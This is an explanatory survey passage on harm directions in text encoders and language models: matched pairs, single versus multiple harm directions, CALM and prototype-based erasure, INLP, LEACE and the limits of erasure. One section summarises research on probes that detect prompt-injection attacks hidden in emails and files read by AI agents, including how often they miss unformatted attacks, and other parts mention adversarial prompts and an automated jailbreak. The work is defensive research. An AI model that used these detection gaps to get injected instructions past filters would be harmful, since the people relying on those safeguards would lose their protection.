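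Minimal editing can also introduce a confound. If every harmful text is an original and every harmless one is a rewrite, the direction may partly represent traces of the rewriting, such as words that the language model used for rewriting produces often. Making half of the pairs by rewriting harmless texts to be harmful would balance this. Discarding pairs when the rewrite fails, as SafeDIG does, may make the direction represent mainly the kinds of harm that are easy to remove, because harm spread throughout a text is harder to edit out than a single phrase.

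Emotional intensity is even harder to separate from violence, because a peaceful version of a violent scene is nearly always calmer. A developer can add harmless texts that are just as intense, such as descriptions of a rescue or a football final, but has to think of each such property in advance.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured which differences each kind of matched example removes. They studied AI agents that read emails and files that may contain an attacker's hidden instructions. Researchers usually take the harmless examples from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so the attacks also differ from them in position and amount of text. A classifier given only the position and the lengths reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

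The team then added two kinds of harmless examples to the training data: the same moment in the conversation without the attack, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table shows how often the probes wrongly flagged three kinds of harmless text, as medians over six models.

| Added to the training data | Same moment, no attack | Harmless notice in attack format | Harmless instruction to a person |
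|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Same moment without the attack | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each set of added examples mainly reduced false alarms on the kind of text it matched. Adding examples from the same moment only lowered the false-alarm rate for formatting from 96% to 89%. The last column shows results for instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, which no probe was trained on. With both additions, the probes still flagged about a quarter of these instructions, so matched examples only partly help with confounds that the developer didn't anticipate.

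The full version of the method also trains on attacks without their usual formatting. In applications that the probes hadn't seen, it caught only 58% of these unformatted attacks at the default threshold, while the standard probe caught 95%. Much of that gap came from the threshold, because the new probe was better at ranking these attacks above harmless text from the same moment, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78. A developer who changes the pairs therefore has to set the threshold again, preferably on text from the application where the filter will run.

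## Is there one direction for harm or many?

A developer who wants to block violence, hate speech and fraud can build one direction for all three or a separate direction for each. A single direction takes less work and might catch a kind of harm that nobody thought to include, but it only works if the encoder represents different harms in a similar way. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether it does, partly because they measured different things.

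*Keep It CALM* provides the most detailed evidence on a frozen encoder. It examines the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, which can represent a whole prompt as one vector with 768 coordinates. ChatGPT wrote 30 words or short phrases for each of seven kinds of harm: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. For example, the violence list includes "ambush" and the illegal activity list includes "forgery". ChatGPT also wrote harmless lists of the same size for comparison.

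### Do different harms overlap?

The team represented each category with a subspace instead of a single direction. To find it, they subtracted the average embedding of the category's phrases from each phrase's embedding and took the $k$ directions along which the embeddings vary most.

Principal angles measure how far apart two such subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to $k$ angles. Two adjoining walls of a room have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, because both walls contain the vertical direction and their horizontal directions are perpendicular. Averaging the squared cosines of the angles gives a single number for the overlap:

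$$\mathrm{overlap}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_j$$

Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1, and the two walls have an overlap of 0.5. Random subspaces of $k$ directions in 768 dimensions have an average overlap of $k/768$, or about 0.01 when $k = 8$.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two samples of the same harmful category (5, 10, 20 phrases each) | 0.34, 0.56, 0.65 |
| Two samples of the same harmless category (5, 10, 20 phrases each) | 0.37, 0.62, 0.73 |
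| Two different harmful categories | 0.028 |
| Two unrelated harmless categories | 0.021 |
| Two groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |

The first two rows show that a subspace depends heavily on which phrases the developer chooses, much as gender directions depend on their seed words. This dependence is at most slightly worse for harm than for other subjects. The team wanted the two samples to share no phrases, but two samples of 20 from a list of 30 must share at least ten, so the figures for 20 phrases are probably too high.

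The last three rows compare categories, with dog breeds, such as hounds and terriers, as an example of categories that clearly belong together. By this measure, different harms have little more in common than unrelated harmless subjects do.

The team also tested whether a subspace built from six harmful categories covers the seventh. They defined a text's coverage as the share of its embedding's squared length that lies inside the subspace. Coverage of the seventh category stayed far below that of the other six, and adding more directions didn't close the gap.

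This comparison is somewhat biased against the seventh category, because a subspace always fits the phrases used to build it better than new ones. If the 180 phrases from six categories had unrelated embeddings, they would span a 180-dimensional subspace that covered them perfectly but covered only 180/768, or 23%, of a new unrelated phrase. New phrases from the same six categories would probably score lower too, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the change of category.

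Finally, the team measured how many directions the harmful phrases need, using the effective rank. If $p_j$ is the share of the variation along the $j$th direction, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big).$$

Effective rank is 10 when variation is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 when it is concentrated in one. Single categories had an effective rank of about 22, and all seven together had 187. Both are close to the maximum, since 30 phrases can vary around their average in at most 29 directions, and 210 phrases in at most 209. The two figures are not quite consistent, because seven categories with an effective rank of 22 each, plus six directions for the differences between their averages, can reach at most 7 × 22 + 6 = 160. But even an effective rank of 160 would be far too high for a compact subspace.

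### What the subspaces can't show

These results don't rule out a single direction for harm, because the team subtracted each category's average before comparing categories. Suppose all harmless texts are at (0,0,0), two violent texts are at (5,1,0) and (5,−1,0), and two hateful texts are at (5,0,1) and (5,0,−1). After centring, the violent texts vary only along the second coordinate and the hateful ones only along the third, so the two subspaces have zero overlap. But centring also removed the value of 5 that both categories share in the first coordinate, which separates all the harmful texts from the harmless ones.

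The overlap of 0.028 therefore means that the differences among violent phrases are unlike the differences among hateful phrases. This is expected, because the difference between "riot" and "strangulation" has little to do with the difference between "sexist" and "xenophobic". The effective rank has the same limitation, because it reflects every difference between phrases, including topic and grammar.

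One of the team's results could be evidence for a single direction of harm. They trained a logistic regression, which uses just one direction, to separate harmful terms of all seven kinds from unrelated harmless ones. It flagged 94.5% of the harmful terms held out from training and only 3.4% of the harmless ones.

The same result could arise without a shared component. Suppose each kind of harm moves embeddings along its own axis, and the seven axes are at right angles. A direction at an equal angle to all seven would still register each harm at $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 38%, of its full strength. For 55 kinds of harm, it would be 13%. So one direction can detect several unrelated harms, but the signal gets weaker as their number grows. Leaving a whole category out of training would help tell the two explanations apart, because a direction made from seven separate axes would not detect a harm on an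 eighth.

### Why covering more harm also affects harmless text

The same classifier wrongly flagged 27.0% of safety-adjacent terms, about eight times the rate for ordinary terms. The safety-adjacent terms came from five lists covering combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery.

Some of these errors were unavoidable for any filter given only the word, because "bleeding" is on both the self-harm and medical lists, and "skinning" is on both the shocking and butchery lists. Other errors probably come from the training data. The harmless training terms were words like "waterfall" and "sandwich", so the classifier never had to distinguish stabbing from surgery. Adding surgery and boxing to the harmless side would probably reduce the 27%, as matched examples did for Kale and Vishwanath's probes, but it might also make the classifier miss more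 harm.

*Keep It CALM* goes on to examine what happens when a safeguard erases the whole harmful subspace from every prompt. If the subspace covers a share $c$ of an embedding's squared length, the cosine between the embedding before and after erasure is

$$\sqrt{1-c}.$$

So $c$ measures success for a harmful text and damage for a harmless one. Adding a direction to the subspace can't lower $c$ for any text, so it improves coverage of harm but may also increase the damage to permitted text. This trade-off between coverage and selectivity gets worse the more harmless meaning lies along the added directions.

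In the invented encoder from the first section, the violence direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) covers only 5% of the other harmful text, whose embedding is (1, 1, 6). Adding the third coordinate as a second direction raises this to 99.9%, but it also raises coverage of the surgery text from 68% to 94% and of the peaceful version of scene B from 33% to 99%. Erasing both directions would reduce the peaceful scene's cosine similarity to its original embedding to 0.08, so almost none of its meaning would survive.

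The real encoder behaved similarly. When the team erased a pooled subspace for all seven categories, the harmful terms changed most, followed by the safety-adjacent terms and then the ordinary ones. They measured this by cosine and by how many of a term's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. Larger subspaces did more damage to the safety-adjacent terms and eventually affected the ordinary ones too. The order was the same in T5, a text encoder from a different family, and in a larger CLIP encoder, although the amount of damage differed.

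### Giving each category its own direction

The team's remedy, also called CALM, keeps the seven categories separate and pairs each harmful phrase with a harmless one, such as "beating" with "drumming" or "charred body" with "burnt toast". It scales every embedding to length one, then computes each category's direction as the difference between the mean embeddings of that category's harmful and harmless phrases.

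CALM first selects the categories relevant to a prompt. For each pair of phrases, it subtracts the prompt's cosine similarity to the harmless phrase from its cosine similarity to the harmful one. It combines these differences into a score for each category, giving more weight to larger differences, and selects up to three categories with positive scores. If no category has a positive score, it leaves the prompt unchanged. Otherwise, it checks each token's vector against the selected directions and moves any vector on the harmful side of a category's boundary the shortest distance that puts it on the harmless side. CALM applies a similar correction to the image generator during the first 30% of the steps that turn noise into a picture.

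On harmful prompts, including adversarial ones, the full method produced unsafe images 6.7% of the time, compared with 45.6% for erasing one pooled subspace. These are averages over three trials with only 30 prompts each, so 6.7% is an average of two images per trial, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The cause of the gap is harder to identify because the two methods differ in several ways. CALM uses pairs, selects categories and corrects the picture during generation. Removing the correction to the text raised CALM's unsafe rate from 6.7% to 28.9%. Using all seven categories instead of at most three left the rate at 6.7%, so selecting categories made no measurable difference to safety. The detector looked only for nudity, however, so this is a poor test of how well a method handles seven kinds of harm. In a broader test with 379 prompts, where a vision-language model judged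 the pictures for all seven harms, CALM lowered the average unsafe rate from 37.8% to 15.9%.

Selecting categories seems to matter more for harmless text. The team compared three ways of editing embeddings, each with 16 directions. A subspace built from pair differences preserved harmless meanings better than one built from the harmful phrases alone. Using category-specific differences, and only on prompts that needed them, preserved those meanings best.

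CALM was also less sensitive to the choice of phrases than the subspaces. With a quarter of the pairs, the unsafe rate on another sample of 30 prompts was 8.9%, compared with 10.0% with all of them. When two other language models wrote new pairs, the unsafe rate on three sets of adversarial prompts ranged from 1% to 21%, compared with 80% to 96% without any defence. Averaging the pair differences probably cancels much of the variation between phrases that makes the subspaces unstable.

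### Splitting a single category

A single category of harm may also need several directions. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) represent each of the same seven categories with up to 16 prototypes. They wrote 400 prompts per category and a version of each that kept everything except the harmful concept. They generated four images from each version and embedded them with CLIP's image encoder. They then subtracted each harmless embedding from each harmful one and sorted the differences into 16 groups. The average of each group is a prototype, which is therefore a difference of means for one way of expressing the concept.

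For "sexual", four of the 16 prototypes represented explicit female nudity, three represented underwear and swimwear, two represented male bodies, and four represented artistic styles. Two more matched pin-up photography and the look of particular influencers, and the last was noise. A nudity detector found less nudity in the generated images as the number of prototypes increased, especially once there were 16, but going up to 128 brought little further improvement. "Shocking" followed a similar pattern.

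The improvement from using 16 prototypes instead of one is good evidence that a single direction misses part of the "sexual" category. It doesn't show that the category has 16 natural parts, because the clustering method returns however many groups the researchers ask for. Cai and colleagues chose 16 because it gave a good balance between removing the concept and keeping the pictures faithful to their prompts.

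The prototypes also show how harmless content gets into a category. Five of the 16 prototypes for "illegal activity" are about graffiti, street art or paint, probably because internet captions often associate graffiti with vandalism. One prototype for "violence" is closest to "stadiums", "cheerleader" and "kickoff", and another to "bartender" and "waitress". Splitting a category can therefore improve coverage without solving the selectivity problem, because some prototypes represent things that merely tend to occur alongside the harm.

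### Why a language model can seem to have only one direction

Work on language models appears to show the opposite. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 narrow kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate, in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes had an average accuracy of 90% on held-out data. In all but one layer, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 probe directions, which means the directions were nearly parallel.

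The results disagree because one study measured how harmful phrases vary among themselves, while the other measured the directions of probes that separate harmful prompts from safe ones. Shah and colleagues also define effective rank differently from *Keep It CALM*, but this doesn't explain the disagreement. If one dimension accounts for 95% and the remaining 5% is spread evenly over 54 others, the formula above gives an effective rank of 1.5, still far below 187.

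The safe prompts are a problem, though. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten safe ones, which were everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Wang and colleagues found that probes trained against Alpaca can learn a dataset's style instead of harm. If all 55 probes learn the same difference in style, they will be nearly parallel even if the harms have nothing in common.

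For example, let the first coordinate represent the style of the harmful dataset, the second violence and the third fraud. Violent prompts are at (6,2,0), fraudulent ones at (6,0,2) and harmless everyday instructions at (0,0,0). The differences between the harmful and harmless prompts are (6,2,0) and (6,0,2), which have a cosine of 0.90, and one direction accounts for 95% of their combined squared length. If the harmless prompts instead match the harmful ones in style, at (6,0,0), the differences are (0,2,0) and (0,0,2), which are perpendicular. The same encoder then seems to have two unrelated directions for harm.

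Two further results suggest that something like this happened. The team checked which words the probes scored highest in ordinary text. The top ten for weapons in one layer and for data theft in another had nine words in common, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". These look more like traces of news reports than signs of harm. The team also sorted the probes into clusters and compared these with the broader categories the 55 harms belong to. They agreed only at chance level, with an average score of 0.0003 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the differences between probes don't clearly reflect harm either.

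The shared direction has some connection to harmful behaviour. Subtracting it from Llama's activations lowered the success rate of one automated attack from 94% to 50%. The same procedure didn't help Qwen2 7B, where the attack succeeded every time.

A single direction also did not contain all the information. When the team removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%. Whatever distinguishes the harmful prompts from the everyday instructions therefore spans at least two directions.

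### A shared part and separate parts

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the style problem by using matched pairs. One pair consists of two requests for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for illegal cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes. They wrote 100 such pairs for each of 11 categories and computed a difference of means for each category in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also computed a general harm direction from another 100 pairs drawn from all 11 categories.

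They then split each category's direction into two parts, one along the general direction and one at right angles to it. If the general direction contained everything about harm, the second part would represent only the topic. To check this, they added the second part to the models' activations on harmless instructions and asked the models whether each instruction could cause harm.

The part specific to hate, harassment and violence (a single category here) and the part specific to adult content made the models call harmless instructions harmful much more often. In Qwen2.5 7B, the hate and violence part raised the rate by 61 percentage points. The parts specific to child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories, which include fraud, malware and economic harm, had little or no effect. The ranking of categories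 was almost identical across the three models, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, so the pattern is unlikely to be noise.

This seems to me the best evidence available on the question, and it supports an answer between one direction and many. In these models, a single direction represents much of what makes fraud or malware harmful, but it misses part of what makes hate or sexual content harmful. This general direction may also partly represent refusal, because the team kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

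How much a single direction captures depends on how similar the separate directions are. If $n$ directions of length one have an average cosine of $r$, the share of their squared length that lies along their common average is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

The directions for the six kinds of moral concern that Reblitz-Richardson studied have an average cosine of 0.26, so a single shared direction would capture about 38% of their squared length on average. It would be useful for all six, but most of each would lie outside it.

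Other studies of language models also find structure shared by different kinds of harm. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds directions for harmful and harmless personas (characters a model can play) and finds that the first principal component of these directions separates the two groups cleanly. Probes using only a few such components often transferred better between deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than probes using all of the activations. The improvement was greatest where ordinary probes transferred badly.

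A shared direction works less well for harms that depend on social context. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses LDA to compute a harm score at each layer of two language models, then measures how steadily that score rises across layers. On this measure of steadiness, violence scored 0.81 and 0.83 in the two models, while harmless text scored 0.49 and 0.48. Social stereotypes scored 0.58 and 0.55, much closer to harmless text, and the paper concludes that they need more than one direction. This fits the weak results on implicit hate that Ermellino and colleagues got from both encoders and decoders.

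### Why encoders and chat models may differ

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for malware, hate speech and weapons in much the same way, so a common signal for all three is useful. CLIP learned to match captions with pictures, and a picture of a riot has little in common with a picture of a forged passport, so a general harm direction would be less useful in a CLIP encoder. Captions that express disgust or alarm might still produce one.

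Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They identified a small set of weights that matter for producing one kind of harmful answer, and found that many of the same weights matter for other kinds. It was mainly in models trained for safety that these weights were clearly separate from those behind ordinary abilities. In OLMo 3, which was released in versions from successive stages of training, the separation grew gradually and increased most after training on human preferences.

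The evidence is indirect because it concerns how models produce harmful text, whereas a filter only has to recognise it. When Orgad and colleagues disabled the shared weights, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. A model could therefore have one mechanism for producing harm and many directions for recognising it.

The number of coordinates per vector may also matter. Teo, Abdullaev and Nguyen (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, trained probes to tell positive from negative emotions and tested them on emotions left out of training. The probes did clearly better on models with more than about 2,000 coordinates per vector than on models with fewer. But the models with more coordinates also had more parameters and different training data, so the number of coordinates may not be the cause. Stable Diffusion's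 text encoder has only 768 coordinates, but so does BERT, which contains usable directions for many kinds of harmful request.

Researchers can find one direction or many in the same encoder, depending on which harmless text they use or how they combine categories. Comparing every harm with the same unrelated text makes the directions look alike, and subtracting each category's average makes them look unrelated. The length of the texts may matter too, since *Keep It CALM* used single words and short phrases while the studies of language models mostly used whole requests. Two requests share a purpose and much of their grammar, so they differ in fewer ways unrelated to harm than two isolated words do.

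A fairer test for a frozen encoder would build a direction for each category from matched pairs of full prompts. The average cosine between these directions would show how much the harms share. Scoring each category with a direction built from the others would show whether the shared part is enough to detect a new kind of harm. Even a direction that passed this test might need more than one threshold, since Tsatsos found that a threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another.

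## What does erasing a direction remove, and what does it leave?

Erasing a direction tests whether it contains all the information about violence in an encoder's vectors. If a classifier can still tell violent texts from peaceful ones after the erasure, some of that information must lie in other directions.

### Gender after hard debiasing

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) ran this test on word vectors after hard debiasing, which removes the gender direction from every word that should be neutral. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, like "mother", and took the 500 most female and 500 most male of the rest, based on their scores before debiasing. A clustering algorithm then sorted the debiased vectors into two groups without using labels. They also trained a support vector machine with a curved boundary on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000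 others.

They repeated both tests on GN-GloVe, a set of word vectors trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate so that users could drop that coordinate. The table shows how often each test recovered a word's original gender. For GN-GloVe, "before" refers to ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

| Vectors | Clustering, before | Clustering, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
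|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard debiasing | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Most of the gender information remained because removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes the distances between words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Across professions, the correlation between a word's original gender score and its number of male neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but "does not determine it".

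The labels in these tests came from the gender direction, so the results show only that the rest of the vector predicts the erased part. Some of what remains may not be gender. If a word is close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", a classifier can guess its stereotype from the type of job. A safety filter would have the same problem. A text about bombs is still about bombs after a perfect erasure of harm, so a classifier could guess that it is probably harmful. Recovering a concept after erasure proves that the erasure didn't hide it, but not that the encoder has a second direction for it.

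### Removing one direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which keeps erasing directions until a newly trained linear classifier can't predict the concept better than guessing. Each round trains a classifier on the current vectors, then projects them onto the space at right angles to the classifier's weights. With two classes, each round removes one dimension.

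Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to GloVe vectors, using 7,500 female-leaning, 7,500 male-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy in telling the two genders apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. In a separate comparison, the classifier was right 54.4% of the time after they removed ten learned directions, and 80.7% of the time after they removed the differences between Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs. Hand-picked pairs therefore miss a lot of what a classifier can use, even when the developer removes all ten differences instead of only their main component.

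After all 35 rounds, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, but a support vector machine with a curved boundary, the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance on the same vectors. So a developer who tests an erasure with only one non-linear classifier can wrongly conclude that it worked.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments and found that a single projection along the difference of means removes what INLP needs 10 to 15 rounds to remove. Ravfogel and colleagues had taken the many rounds as a sign that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, which seems to be wrong, at least for linear classifiers. The difference of means takes every example into account, whereas a support vector machine's direction depends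 mostly on the examples near the boundary between the classes, so removing that direction can leave the bulk of the two classes separated.

INLP's extra rounds also had side effects. After INLP, the vectors agreed better with human judgements of word similarity (a correlation of 0.489 instead of 0.373). This improvement had nothing to do with removing gender, since Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to their single one. The single projection alone changed the words' neighbours less than INLP did, but a non-linear classifier still recovered gender 81.6% of the time, a weakness it shares with INLP.

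### Why one projection is enough for linear classifiers

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if all classes have the same mean embedding, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, which gives the same answer for every text. This is true for any convex loss function, such as the one logistic regression uses. They also proved the converse, that if no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess under any such loss, all classes must have the same mean embedding.

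For one half of the proof, suppose both classes have the same mean embedding $\mu$. A linear classifier gives a text with embedding $x$ the score $w\cdot x+b$, so its average score on each class is $w\cdot\mu+b$. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, so always answering $w\cdot\mu+b$ does at least as well as the classifier. For the other half, suppose the means differ. Then logistic regression can improve on the best constant guess by giving slightly higher scores to texts that lie further along the difference between the means.

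Removing the difference of means makes the two means equal. Let $\delta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$ be the difference and $v=\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$ the direction. Erasing $v$ from every embedding turns the difference into

$$\delta-(\delta\cdot v)\,v=0.$$

Erasing any other unit direction $g$ leaves a difference of $\delta-(\delta\cdot g)\,g$, which has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, where $c$ is the cosine between $g$ and $v$. Even a direction with a cosine of 0.9 leaves 44% of the difference's length. A direction from ten word pairs can therefore fail, because the difference between ten female words and ten male ones need not be parallel to the difference between thousands of stereotyped words.

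The theorem leaves two gaps that matter for a filter. The first is that it doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. In the invented encoder from the first section, erasing the violence direction gave the two violent scenes the embeddings (1.28, −0.96, 1) and (−0.96, 0.72, 2), and the peaceful ones (0.16, −0.12, 1) and (0.16, −0.12, 2). Both classes now have the mean (0.16, −0.12, 1.5), so the erasure meets the theorem's condition. But in the first two coordinates, both peaceful scenes lie at the mean and both violent ones lie 1.4 away. A classifier that measures this distance identifies all four correctly.

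The other gap is that the theorem covers average loss, not accuracy. Suppose three harmful texts score −1, −1 and 2, and three harmless ones all score 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression on these scores can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. But blocking every text that scores below −0.5 catches two of the three harmful texts and no harmless ones.

### Changing the vectors as little as possible

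Many linear maps make the class means equal, including one that sends every embedding to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. Its formula is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu).$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, $\mu$ is the average embedding of all the texts, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The whitening matrix $W=(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. The superscript $+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ contains the covariances between the coordinates of the embedding and the class labels. LEACE whitens the embedding, picks out the part that correlates with the labels, converts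 this part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

For two classes and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

The weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ point in the same direction as LDA's, so LEACE uses the LDA direction to measure how much of the concept an embedding contains, then moves the embedding along the difference of means by that amount. The simpler projection uses the difference of means for both steps.

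Simple projection and LEACE can differ a lot when coordinates are correlated. Suppose the second coordinate represents sport, and sport also raises the first. Two harmful texts are at (5,4) and (−3,−4), and two harmless ones are at (3,4) and (−5,−4). The difference of means is (2,0), so simple projection deletes the whole first coordinate and moves the texts by 5, 3, 3 and 5. LEACE uses the first coordinate minus the second, which is 1 for both harmful texts and −1 for both harmless ones. It therefore changes the first coordinate by only 1, lowering it for the harmful texts and raising it for the harmless ones. One harmful and one harmless text end up at (4,4), and the other two at (−4,−4), with the information about sport intact.

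Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's embeddings of short biographies. After erasure, a linear classifier could predict a person's gender no better than by guessing, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often that classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the team retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose again to 0.158. The gap can return because erasure equalises the mean embeddings of women and men across all biographies together, and the means can still differ within a single profession, such as nursing.

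A second experiment shows how much side damage can distort a conclusion. The team erased parts of speech (such as noun and verb) from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse it became at predicting words, to find out where it uses them. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the concept, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible, because removing hundreds of dimensions harms prediction for many reasons besides the loss of parts of speech.

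### What survives on new data

LEACE makes the class means equal only for the texts used to compute it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limitation matters for CLIP and three other frozen image encoders. They erased attributes such as high cheekbones from the embeddings of celebrity photographs and tried to recover them in three ways.

| Attempt to recover the attribute | AUC after LEACE |
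|---|---|
| Linear probe, on the data used for erasure | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear probe, on photographs of other people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on photographs of other people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row holds by construction, so a developer learns nothing by checking an erasure on the data that produced it. The linear guarantee carried over to new photographs fairly well, but He and colleagues had a very large dataset. They show that, on new data, the squared difference remaining between the means grows in proportion to the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples. A developer with 200 texts and an encoder with 768 coordinates should therefore expect much weaker protection.

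The last row is the more serious problem for removing a concept completely. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every non-linear classifier from detecting the concept without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. Earlier attempts at non-linear erasure worked against one family of classifiers but failed against others.

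Whether erasure passes these tests depends on which model uses the embeddings. An image generator is a large non-linear network, so it may still be able to draw the erased concept even when the class means are equal.

### What erasure damages

Erasing a concept can also remove permitted information that correlates with it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) attribute this problem in methods like INLP to the classifiers that choose the directions. They prove that a classifier can rely on other features even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy.

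Suppose the first coordinate represents harm and the second represents weapons. The harmful training texts are about weapons, at (1,1), and the harmless ones are about gardening, at (−1,−1). The first coordinate alone separates them with a margin of 1. Using both coordinates widens the margin to 1.41, so training a support vector machine gives the direction (0.71, 0.71). Erasing it moves every training text to (0,0), which removes the topic along with the harm. But a harmful text about gardening at (1,−1) and a harmless one about weapons at (−1,1) both score zero along this direction, so erasure leaves them unchanged and just as easy to tell apart.

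The difference of means is (2,2) here and has the same fault. The fault therefore comes from the data as much as from the method, and matched pairs would avoid it.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the damage with classifiers that didn't use the erased concept. One predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the erased concept was the presence of negation words like "nobody" and "never". INLP should have left this classifier's accuracy unchanged, but accuracy fell to chance at every degree of correlation between negation and contradiction except zero. Stopping early wasn't safe either, because in a synthetic test the classifier relied on the concept more after a few rounds than before the first. A drop in performance after INLP is therefore poor evidence that a model was using the concept. Kumar and colleagues recommend first trying an erasure method on a classifier known not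 to use the concept, which is an easy check for a safety filter too.

LEACE doesn't need a trained classifier and removes only one direction for a two-class concept, but it still makes correlated concepts harder to detect. When He et al. erased the presence of a chest tube from chest X-ray embeddings, a linear detector's AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube.

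This happens because 88% of the images with a tube in their data show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without a tube. If a pneumothorax adds $d$ to the detector's score, images with a tube would average $0.88d$ and the others $0.11d$. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, so it has to lower the scores of images with a tube by $0.77d$ relative to the others. Treated cases, which have both a pneumothorax and a tube, therefore became much harder to detect. Against images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube, their AUC fell from 0.949 to 0.614, while that of untreated cases fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

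A filter that erases violence from all text would probably also affect descriptions of injuries, since violent texts mention injuries more often than other texts. This may partly explain why, in *Keep It CALM*, erasing a harmful subspace damaged safety-adjacent terms more than ordinary ones.

A small neural network lost much less, as its AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the medical information was still there, but a linear detector could no longer use it. Some information about the tubes also remained, because a classifier could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771.

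He et al. prove that part of this conflict is unavoidable. If the erased concept and the permitted one are correlated, no method can at once make the overall means equal, remove the erased concept among texts with the same permitted label, and keep the permitted concept linearly readable. Their alternative gives up equal overall means. It removes only the average difference between images with and without a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, much as matched pairs remove differences in topic. The linear detector's AUC then recovered to 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis as after LEACE.

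### Can harm be erased without harming anything else?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that a developer can erase harmful concepts from a language model without degrading its benign abilities when those concepts lie in a linear subspace. They offer a proof that this is impossible in the general non-linear case, because the only function that makes the vectors independent of harm with minimal loss is a constant, which erases everything.

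Results from He and colleagues show that linear erasure damages benign abilities that correlate with the erased concept. The impossibility theorem is false as stated. For example, an embedding could have two independent coordinates, one for harm and one for topic. Replacing the harm coordinate with its average makes the embedding independent of harm and keeps the topic, which is far less destructive than replacing the whole embedding with a constant. A more defensible version of the theorem would be that perfect erasure must remove some benign information when that information depends on harm.

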